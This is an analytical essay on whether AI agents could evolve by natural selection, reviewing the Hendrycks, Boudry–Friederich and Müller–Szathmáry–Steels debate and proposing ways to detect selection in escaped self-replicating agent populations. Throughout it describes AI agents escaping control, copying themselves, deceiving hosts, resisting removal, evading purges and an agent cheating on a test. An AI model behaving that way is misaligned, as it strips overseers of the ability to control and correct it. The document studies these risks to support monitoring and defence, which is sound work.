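Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because users want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some systems spread more than others as customers adopt them and rivals imitate them. In his view, AIs don't have to reproduce, because imitation preserves traits well enough for selection to act on them.

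Selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, operators will more readily switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one so entangled in daily work that removing it is a nuisance. The entangled AI will last even if it has no wish to.

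One objection is that people do all this selecting. Hendrycks replies that competition limits what people can choose, so a developer who keeps the most competitive model is only responding to market pressure. Anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible would have to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that they will compete little.

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by Hendrycks and asked why he had offered verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. The complaint is fair, because Hendrycks's examples show the direction of a selection pressure but not whether a stronger one opposes it. For example, if breaking the law brought an agent 5 percent more customers a year but also a 10 percent chance that its owner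 would have to withdraw it, the law-abiding agent would spread faster.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Breeders mostly favoured gentle dogs and killed those that attacked people, so selection made dogs less aggressive. They think Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. It starts from the minimal sense, which includes breeding, but its conclusion follows only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

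Their test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. Current AI passes easily, since GPT-4 did not bring about its successor by outcompeting other models in the wild. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's point about competition with the history of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers can see that an airliner has crashed, whereas Hendrycks notes that an AI that only appears to do its job well may keep its customers. Competition could then favour AIs that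 flatter users and conceal mistakes, though these behaviours fall far short of resisting removal.

An AI that is a nuisance to switch off is a harder case for the domestication view. Darwin described an intermediate kind of selection, unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without meaning to change the breed. Operators who keep an AI because removing it is too much trouble would be selecting for entanglement in the same way. The AI counts as domesticated because they control its reproduction, but they do not want the trait they are favouring.

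Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. AI systems that varied, copied themselves without human supervision, and competed for computing time and money could start to evolve by natural selection, and might come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. The two philosophers started with very different views, but writing their paper made Friederich less worried that evolution would produce selfish AI and led Boudry to take the possibility more seriously.

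### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The distinction resembles that between domesticated and feral populations. Müller and colleagues think AI could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario fairly soon.

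They describe several ways this could happen. Agents could become able to copy themselves with heritable differences, perhaps after gaining leverage over people by deceiving them. People could also give up control without any escape by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify. Breeding could weaken control too. Breeding cattle for milk and sheep for wool did not make the animals harder to manage, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets people control it.

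Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the many people choosing among open-weight models are breeders, much like the medieval farmers who produced crop varieties without any central plan. Their differing tastes should pull AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will prevail. Müller and colleagues add that later users may undo a developer's work by selecting for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but attributes the harm to the people who want those traits, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

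On cognitive ability, Boudry notes that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players and are no harder to control. The example shows that skill need not bring a desire to escape, but a chess program can only move pieces, while developers now select for abilities such as writing software and finding security flaws. An agent with those abilities might escape while doing an ordinary task, as OpenAI's agents did, without any drive to survive.

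The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. Müller and colleagues see such open-ended self-improvement as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that researchers chose the coding tests used to select which agents had offspring. Boudry seems right about who did the selecting, but one agent cheated on a test, a reminder that breeders can select for something they did not want.

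Müller and colleagues expect AI to become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. It also reports their claim that an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need. Boudry answers that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison suits agents that depend on machines people maintain, but it would fail if the agents could maintain those machines themselves, because they would then be competitors, and a competitor can do well after its rival has gone.

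The PNAS paper goes further and suggests that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of many-celled life. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks calls the paper's analysis sound but doubts this claim. AI systems are growing more complex and working in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

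### The letter and the reply

In a letter that PNAS published in July, Boudry condensed these objections and argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their position on three main grounds in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded.

They invoked the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They went further, arguing that if the range of expert opinion about a risk includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

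In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the harm a technology might do but ignores the harm of going without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is willing to consider a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, but wants more input from biologists and psychologists on whether AI systems have goals or interests at all.

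The second reason was that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, which Müller and colleagues call "phenotypic" evaluation, and might therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. Statistics support this concern. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no escape attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 300 attempts per million runs. That limit holds only if the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

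Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genetics. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. People could stop planting those potatoes, but they might not be able to recall an AI that had copied itself to machines they didn't control, so a breeder's rare mistake matters more with AI than in farming.

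The third ground was the self-copying that Pan and colleagues and Air and colleagues had observed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce it, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's answer to the reply does not discuss these results. The results weaken the claim that domestication is total, since a few systems made copies that nobody had asked for, but they do not show that selection has begun.

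Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they meant only that people knew the routes to such a disease beforehand and could have regulated them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes. The analogy doesn't help settle how quickly escaped agents would evolve.

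### Whether escape changes what selection favours

Both sides accept that AIs would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision, varied and competed over many generations. They agree that releasing self-replicating agents should be banned, though Boudry thinks some will probably get loose eventually anyway. They disagree about how large the consequences of an escape would be.

Once an AI agent escaped, its developer would no longer decide which agents to copy, and the agent's descendants would depend on finding machines and avoiding removal. Boudry concludes that language models show only the appearance of deception, because deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas misleading a user does not lead to more copies of a chatbot. But an escaped agent that convinced a hosting company it was a paying customer could run there and make copies, while one that failed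 could not. If agents differed in this skill and their copies inherited the difference, deception would help the deceiver in the sense Boudry requires.

Escape would not supply the heritable differences that selection needs, however. Boudry and Friederich also suggest that intelligent agents could plan their own evolution, in which case selection might not be blind. Such planning is plausible for a single agent choosing what to give its replicas, but many independent agents would not necessarily share a plan. People plan their families, for example, without anyone planning the human population. Selection among lineages could therefore remain blind even if every agent in them acted with foresight.

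Efforts to remove escaped agents could also create selection pressure. Müller and colleagues argue that any control that is not completely successful will select for the ability to evade it. Boudry largely agrees, but expects a stalemate like the one with computer viruses.

Resistance is less likely to arise in a small population. Suppose one agent in 10,000 carries a note that would let it survive a particular purge. A purge of 1,000 agents would leave a survivor only about 10 percent of the time, whereas a purge of 100,000 would almost certainly leave several. Purging a population while it is still small could therefore eliminate it without breeding resistance, even if the method is imperfect.

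### How long the mark of human selection would last

Domesticated animals that escape do not become wild again at once. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. The reader expected AI selected for docility to keep much of that docility after escaping too.

Boudry and Friederich's account of dogs gives a reason for caution, because thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the wolf's instincts. AI has no wild ancestor with a survival instinct to revert to. The nearest equivalent is a model before its developers train it to be helpful, which has learned to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie and want to live.

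How long a restraint lasted would depend on how much it reduced replication. Suppose that refusing to use stolen accounts reduces an agent's replicas by 10 percent, and that one agent in 1,000 has lost this restraint. The unrestrained agents would become as common as the restrained ones after about 66 generations, or about 200 days if each copy took three days. If the restraint halved the number of replicas, this would take about ten generations. If all the agents had identical weights and none had lost the restraint, exact copying would preserve it however much it reduced replication.

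Feral dogs may also be a misleading model of how a rogue AI population would start out, because the agents that escaped would not be a random sample of all agents. Someone might have removed their safeguards, or they might have escaped because their training had failed.

Boudry thinks drives such as self-preservation would have to come from programming or from long blind selection. He mentions thousands of generations in one essay and millions in the other. Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes. How long thousands or millions of generations would take depends on the time each copy needs.

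| Time per generation | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, for an agent that copies only text files | 7 days | 19 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Three days, for weights on slow devices | 8 years | 8,200 years |

Particular traits can change much faster than whole sets of drives. Hintze's replicators became accurate copiers within 16 generations, though their design made the improvement easy. An escaped population could lose a restraint or gain a method of evasion within months, long before it evolved anything like an animal's will to live. Changes in particular traits would be enough to justify Müller and colleagues' concern about escape from control, whereas Boudry's reassurance is mainly about the evolution of a whole set of drives.

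### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters less for some policies than for others. Banning the release of self-replicating agents would sacrifice few benefits, so Boudry can support it while rejecting the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues also want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this could end free downloads of open-weight models, which greatly benefit their users. A worst-case rule would ignore those benefits and let the most alarmed experts decide for everyone else. But waiting for proof would also do harm if the first clear evidence was a population that nobody could remove.

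According to Boudry, deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations. The trait would also have to pass from parent to offspring and help its carriers in the environment where selection occurs. Evidence of this in an escaped population should change Boudry's mind about how near the danger is. A similar result in a sealed test environment would be weaker evidence, because researchers would have built that environment.

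A few more years without an escape would do little to reassure Müller and colleagues, because they argue from the worst case. Their forecast should seem less likely if several groups of agents escaped and then died out, or spread for many generations without inheriting better ways to avoid removal. Their argument about breeding would also weaken if developers kept selecting for more capable models and these became no harder to control. Neither side has yet said how large any of these effects would need to be. Rana and Singh (2026) make a related complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

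## Warning signs and how to measure them

In the July 2026 letter where they complain about missing thresholds, Rana and Singh also recommend adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems. It would test whether an agent and the software around it contain a working evolutionary loop, which is a separate question from whether the model is capable, biased or deceptive.

Rana and Singh list five properties to assess. The first is whether the system can start new instances of itself. The second is whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances, and the third is whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning. The fourth is whether something, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to evade removal, favours some variants over others. The fifth is whether the system has access to browsers, cloud accounts or other ways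 of acting on the outside world.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory states, tools, adapters, model merges and deployment settings. They could release an agent only if it stayed within explicit limits. For instance, it could not obtain cloud computers on its own or deploy itself unsupervised, and each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke.

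These rules suit agents that a developer still controls, but they don't measure how evolvable the agents are. Suppose one system passes a garbled summary of its memory to a tenth of its replicas, and another passes an exact file to all of them. Both have heritable persistence, but selection could have a far greater effect on the second. The letter also doesn't cover competition between agents, or how much an agent's success depends on its own traits. Escaped agents would keep no records for an auditor, so investigators would have to work from whatever they could recover.

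Other warning systems focus on behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Its seven indicators include deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorized acquisition of resources. It sets five warning levels above normal operation, from signs seen only in research to a complete failure of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would rank high on this scale, though none of them reproduced. A population of simple agents could also adapt to repeated purges without any of them deceiving anyone.

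### Seven signs

Seven observable changes would suggest that a rogue AI population was becoming more Darwinian. Each can also have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Parameter | Data needed | Who could hold the data | Innocent process that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying routines converge on one form | H | The commands that parents used to start replicas, over several generations | Hosting companies, security companies | Every agent downloads the same public script or update. |
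| Memory survives restarts and reaches replicas | H, V | Dated memory files from parents and their replicas | Hosting companies, device owners | A human operator backs up the files and restores them. |
| Ancestry forms a tree and not a web | B, I | The weights, harness and memory of many agents | Security companies, model-sharing sites | An operator launches agents from successive versions of one template. |
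| Traits spread with the number of copies their carriers leave | S, H | The traits of each parent and replica, and the number of replicas per parent | Several hosting companies together | Carriers happened to land on better machines. |
| Useful changes appear with no human author | V, C | Edit histories, and tests of the agent before and after each change | Researchers who can run recovered agents | A person wrote the change, or the agent found it on a public site. |
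| Abilities that do not help copying disappear | H, for parts that selection does not maintain | The same ability tests on early and late agents | Researchers who can run recovered agents | The agents moved to a smaller or more compressed model. |
| Agents compete for the same hosts | α | Records of one agent displacing another, and of free machines running out | Device owners, hosting and internet companies | An ordinary program closes others to free memory, or defenders remove agents. |

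No single organisation would hold all these data. A hosting company can see which accounts start new machines, but it cannot track a replica that moves to a competitor. A security company may have complete files, but only from the agents it caught. Agents running on a closed model would be the easiest to study, because the developer's servers receive whatever memory each agent loads, whereas agents running on an open-weight model would leave no such central record.

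### Separating selection from copying

The fourth sign is the most direct evidence of selection, and biologists have a standard way to measure it. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in any average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average z̄ is the share of agents that have it. A parent's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Δz is the average z of a parent's copies minus the parent's own z. The first term of the Price equation, the covariance of w and z, is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies on average than those without it. The second term is the average of Δz, with more weight on parents that leave more copies.

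Suppose that 40 of 100 parents carry a useful note. Carriers leave three copies each, and the rest leave 1.5 on average. A carrier's copy keeps the note 90 percent of the time, and a non-carrier's copy gains it 2 percent of the time.

| | Carriers | Non-carriers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Copies | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Copies with the note, on average | 108 | 1.8 | 109.8 |

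The note's share rises from 40 percent to 52.3 percent (109.8 of 210). With perfect copying and no gains, it would have risen to 57.1 percent (120 of 210), so selection adds 17.1 points. Imperfect copying removes the note from 12 copies and adds it to 1.8, a net loss of 10.2 copies, or 4.9 points.

The same rise could occur without selection. Suppose every parent left 2.1 copies, and 27 percent of non-carriers' copies picked up the note from a public website. The share would again rise from 40 to 52.3 percent, but the selection term would be zero and transmission would account for all 12.3 points. An investigator who knew only how common the note was at each date could not tell these two histories apart.

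Selection can also be strong while a trait's share stays steady. If the first population kept the same rates, the note would level off at about 80 percent of agents. Selection would then add 8.7 points every generation and imperfect copying would remove 8.7. Frank points out that the ratio of selection to transmission changes as a trait becomes more or less common, so it isn't a fixed property of the trait. In this example the ratio starts at 3.5 and falls to 1, although nothing about the agents or their copying has changed.

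Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. It divides up a change that has already happened, and the division depends on which version of the equation is used. The version in *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* pairs each parent's fitness with its offspring's trait instead of its own, which would give 15.1 points for selection and −2.8 for transmission in the example above. Investigators therefore have to choose one version before comparing populations.

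Investigators also have to know which agents are the parents of which. Godfrey-Smith points out that talk of heritability and fitness assumes this knowledge, and Gardner's derivation assigns every offspring to exactly one parent. If agents took their harness from one agent and their memory from another, investigators could do the calculation twice, once for the harness and once for the memory, each time treating the agent that supplied that part as the parent.

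Counting copies can give a misleading measure of reproductive success. An agent that starts ten replicas, all of which crash within an hour, has done worse than one that starts two lasting ones. *Measuring Selection for Quantitative Traits in Human Populations* recommends using reproductive value at birth, which estimates a newborn's contribution to future generations. A rough equivalent for agents would be to count only replicas that have made a working copy themselves and to record how long each generation took.

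### Whether the trait caused the success

A positive selection term shows that carriers of a trait left more copies, but not that the trait was the reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. The reward did not depend on following hints, but following them had correlated with correct answers during training.

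Hitchhiking would be common among agents that copy a whole memory file. If a file contains a useful note on obtaining machines and a strange instruction, both spread at the same rate and have the same selection term, so an investigator could easily mistake the instruction for an adaptation.

An experiment can separate the two. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which Malte Andersson cut feathers from the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued them onto others. Males with lengthened tails mated more, so the tail itself mattered. Researchers could run a similar test on recovered agents in a sealed network by randomly adding the note to some copies and deleting it from others. The result would apply fully only if the sealed network resembled the agents' original environment, including its defenders.

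### Ruling out chance and drift in one direction

Traits can also change without selection when the process that alters them is biased in one direction. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, running populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds of arithmetic problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each. In two markets, new agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using rewritten versions of a successful agent's prompt. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and the other charged them for every token they wrote. In a third condition, which had no selection, two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts.

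| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewriting model may well have tended to write more elaborate prompts, which led to longer and better answers. Anyone who saw only the market with fines would probably have credited its whole rise to selection.

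The loss of most lineages is not a warning sign in itself, because chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages in the condition without selection. A collapse to a single founder is better evidence, since it happened in eight of ten runs when tokens cost money and in none of the ten runs without selection. Fewer than one agent a round went bankrupt in the market with fines, which partly explains why it kept nearly as many lineages as the condition without selection, even though selection had clearly raised accuracy.

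The token market is also relevant to the sixth sign. Its agents lost most of their accuracy because selection favored short answers and this model needs to write out its working, whereas Hintze saw a slow decay of unselected traits. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" made the cause of the loss easy to see. Investigators can often read what agents inherit, which is an advantage of studying agents rather than bacteria.

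Nobody could rerun an escaped population with selection switched off, but an approximation is possible. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a "neutral shadow" for a simulated ecosystem, a second population that receives the same gains and losses as the original but has them assigned to species at random. On a running measure of success, scores between 10 and 50 were about as common in the shadow as in the original population, so only scores above 50 were good evidence of adaptation.

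Investigators could shuffle the numbers of copies among the parents and see how often chance matches the real pattern. If they had recovered only five parents, and the two that carried the trait had left the most copies, random shuffling would produce the same result one time in ten. If they had recovered ten parents, and the four carriers had left the most copies, it would happen on average once in 210 shuffles.

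When the agents' parents are unknown, tracking each variant's share of the population over time can still help identify the process behind the changes. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* finds that change over time reveals more about the underlying process than a single snapshot. It also recommends using the frequencies of all variants where possible, because the share of the most common one alone leaves out useful information.

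The frequency increment test, which *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* applies to words and other cultural variants, uses such a series. It rescales each change in a trait's share so that the changes would average zero under pure chance, then checks with a standard statistical test whether the actual average differs from zero. If weekly samples put a note's share at 10, 14, 13, 19, 24 and 28 percent, the average rescaled change would differ from zero just enough to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, despite the dip in the third week.

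Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, warns that the test for selection is reliable only if population size is constant and sampling adds no noise. A population of escaped agents would not stay constant, because it would grow quickly and shrink in purges. Nishino recommends also tracking several unrelated traits that selection doesn't affect, since their random changes show how strong chance is at each stage. In agents, these could be odd spellings and obsolete notes in memory files. Even then, an apparent sign of selection may come from a shared update, which also moves a trait steadily in one direction.

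### Measuring heredity

An investigator can measure copying fidelity by comparing a replica's files with its parent's, but fidelity alone doesn't show that the replica got a trait from its parent. In the worked example, 90 percent of carriers' copies have the note. That figure would be the same if a software update had given the note to 90 percent of all new agents, regardless of their parents.

A useful measure of heredity is the percentage of carriers' copies that have the trait minus the percentage of non-carriers' copies that have it. The difference is 88 points in the original example (90 minus 2) and zero with the software update (90 minus 90). For a trait such as file length, the equivalent is the slope of a line that relates each parent's value to its copies' average. A slope near one means strong heredity, and a slope near zero means none. Replicas can also resemble their parents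 because they share a host, so investigators would ideally compare replicas that moved to new hosts.

A small sample would often be enough to show whether a single trait is copied reliably enough to spread. A note that gives its carriers a 1.5-fold advantage can spread when rare only if its fidelity, the share of carriers' replicas that inherit it, is above 67 percent. If investigators found eight parents with the note and one replica of each, and all eight replicas had it, they could be 95 percent confident that fidelity was above 68 percent.

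Measuring copying accuracy takes much more data for long files. To show that copying is 99.9 percent accurate per line, investigators would need to see about 3,000 lines copied without an error, equivalent to 15 flawless copies of a 200-line file. They should also check that replicas use what they inherit.

### Reconstructing descent

If agents fine-tune or merge their weights, investigators could infer part of their ancestry from the weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare patterns that training leaves in a network's layers. In their benchmarks, the comparison perfectly separated fine-tuned, compressed and trimmed descendants of a model from independent models. It also separated them from models that had only learned to imitate the original model's answers, so it detects inherited weights and not just similar behaviour. But the comparison gives the same score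 in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) matches a suspect model against 37 known base models by reading 100 to 300 megabytes of its weights instead of about 15 gigabytes. In a test on real models, it named the right parent for all 13 derived models, with no false positives. This would help where people now rely on self-reporting, since more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face list no parent.

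The tool can also detect a merge, in which someone blends the weights of two or more models. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a small sample of weights is enough to work out the proportions. For one merged model, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. Such evidence could show directly whether the ancestry of the weights was a tree or a web. The tool can't detect that a model was trained on another's answers, and deliberately disguising the weights might defeat it.

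Investigators might be able to query an agent's model without having its weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit much of this increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses this to infer ancestry. If model B assigns much higher probability than model A to the examples for one task, and is otherwise similar, B probably descends from A. A program then picks the family tree that best fits the comparisons between all pairs of models.

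Over 25 test trees, the method found the right parent for 74 percent of models when it had the original training examples. Guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time in a tree of seven models. Ogawa and colleagues assume that no ancestor is missing, that nobody merged models, and that the investigator knows all the training tasks. Defenders would already have deleted many of a rogue population's ancestors, and when a model's real parent was gone, the method would have to name a surviving model instead.

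None of this helps if all the agents have identical weights, as a first generation probably would. They would differ only in their harnesses and memory files, where shared details that serve no purpose are better evidence of common descent than useful ones. Many agents could independently work out how to run a model on a television box, but they would probably not make the same spelling mistake while writing it down. Hintze's misspelled comment marked a line of descent in this way.

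Researchers can also add such marks on purpose. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for simulations too large to keep a central record of births. Each time an individual reproduces, the program adds a new random number to a list that the offspring inherits. If two lists match through the fortieth number and then differ, the two lines split at about the fortieth generation.

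Smaller numbers save space but can match by chance. With a single binary digit per generation, two lines that separated five generations ago have a 1 in 32 chance of still having identical lists. With a number from 0 to 255, this almost never happens, and a record of 1,000 generations takes only a kilobyte.

Developers could build these marks into a harness before release. The marks would work well in sealed experiments and fairly well for escaped agents that copied their harness exactly. An agent that rewrote its harness might drop them. If agents swapped whole files, the lists would show the history of the files, not of the agents.

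To test whether the agents' ancestry forms a tree, investigators could draw one family tree from the harnesses and another from the memory files. If the two mostly agree, harnesses and memory files have been copied together. If they conflict, agents have been mixing parts from different sources. A change from conflict to agreement over several months would suggest that agents were increasingly reproducing as wholes.

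The shape of a phylogenetic tree can also provide clues. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, simulated evolution under different conditions and found that each condition detectably changed the tree's shape. But they could not yet reliably distinguish the effects of selection from those of geography or specialization. In Avida, a digital evolution platform, some effects reversed when they grouped identical programs together instead of counting each one. Selection would be similarly hard to identify among agents on separate home networks, so tree shape is weak evidence without other data.

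### Populations that hide

All these methods depend on which agents the investigators find. *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* notes that recorded frequencies describe a sample, often gathered over a long period, rather than the whole population. The problem is worse for escaped agents, because the traits most worth tracking are those that help agents avoid discovery.

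Suppose the note in the worked example starts to help its carriers hide, so that defenders now find them half as often as other agents. The carriers' true share of the population rises from 40 to 52.3 percent, but their share of the defenders' sample falls from 40 to about 35 percent, so the trait would seem to be getting rarer while it was spreading.

Ecologists estimate the size of hidden animal populations by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Two security companies could compare their lists of rogue agents in the same way. If one company had found 50 agents and the other 40, with 10 on both lists, the estimate would be 50 × 40 / 10, or 200 agents. This assumes that every agent is equally easy to find. If some agents are good at hiding from both companies, the true number is higher.

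Decoy machines that look like easy hosts would help because they record arriving agents without waiting for an owner to notice something wrong. They would still miss agents that had learned to recognize decoys, so investigators could vary the decoys and check whether the agents on them differ from agents found elsewhere.

### Which signs would come first

Exact copying would be visible from the first day, but it is a poor warning sign because it can occur without selection. Gardner shows that the selection term equals the strength of the link between a trait and fitness multiplied by the trait's variance, which measures how much agents differ in it. In the worked example, these are 0.714 and 0.24, and their product, 0.171, is the 17.1 points that selection added. If all agents are identical, as copies of a computer worm usually are, the variance is zero and so is selection, however accurate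 the copying is. A switch from summarizing memory to copying it exactly is more informative, especially if the lines that switched are growing faster than the others.

Inherited memory would probably be the earliest meaningful sign. Observing it requires only one parent and one replica, and today's agents can already pass on their notes. Useful changes that no human wrote could appear just as early, since agents already edit their own tools. A single change would be weak evidence of evolution, though, and showing that later changes were building on earlier ones would take many generations.

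Convergence on one copying routine would be a warning sign if investigators first saw several routines and then watched the more reliable ones replace the rest. Uniformity alone would not be a warning, because agents from a single escape would share a routine from the beginning. Competition for hosts would show up late and quite suddenly, as in the earlier example of television boxes filling up.

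The loss of unused abilities would probably be the slowest sign to appear. Hintze's unneeded facts decayed over 300 rounds, which would take about two and a half years at three days a copy, or about two days if agents copied only text every ten minutes. Selection for something connected to an ability could remove that ability much sooner, as it did within 25 rounds in the token market.

When a trait spreads because its carriers leave more copies, investigators might first notice after a purge that only carriers survive. They would need samples from before the purge to recognize the spread. With only later samples, they would find the trait in every survivor and could not tell whether it had been rare a week earlier or present in every agent since the escape.
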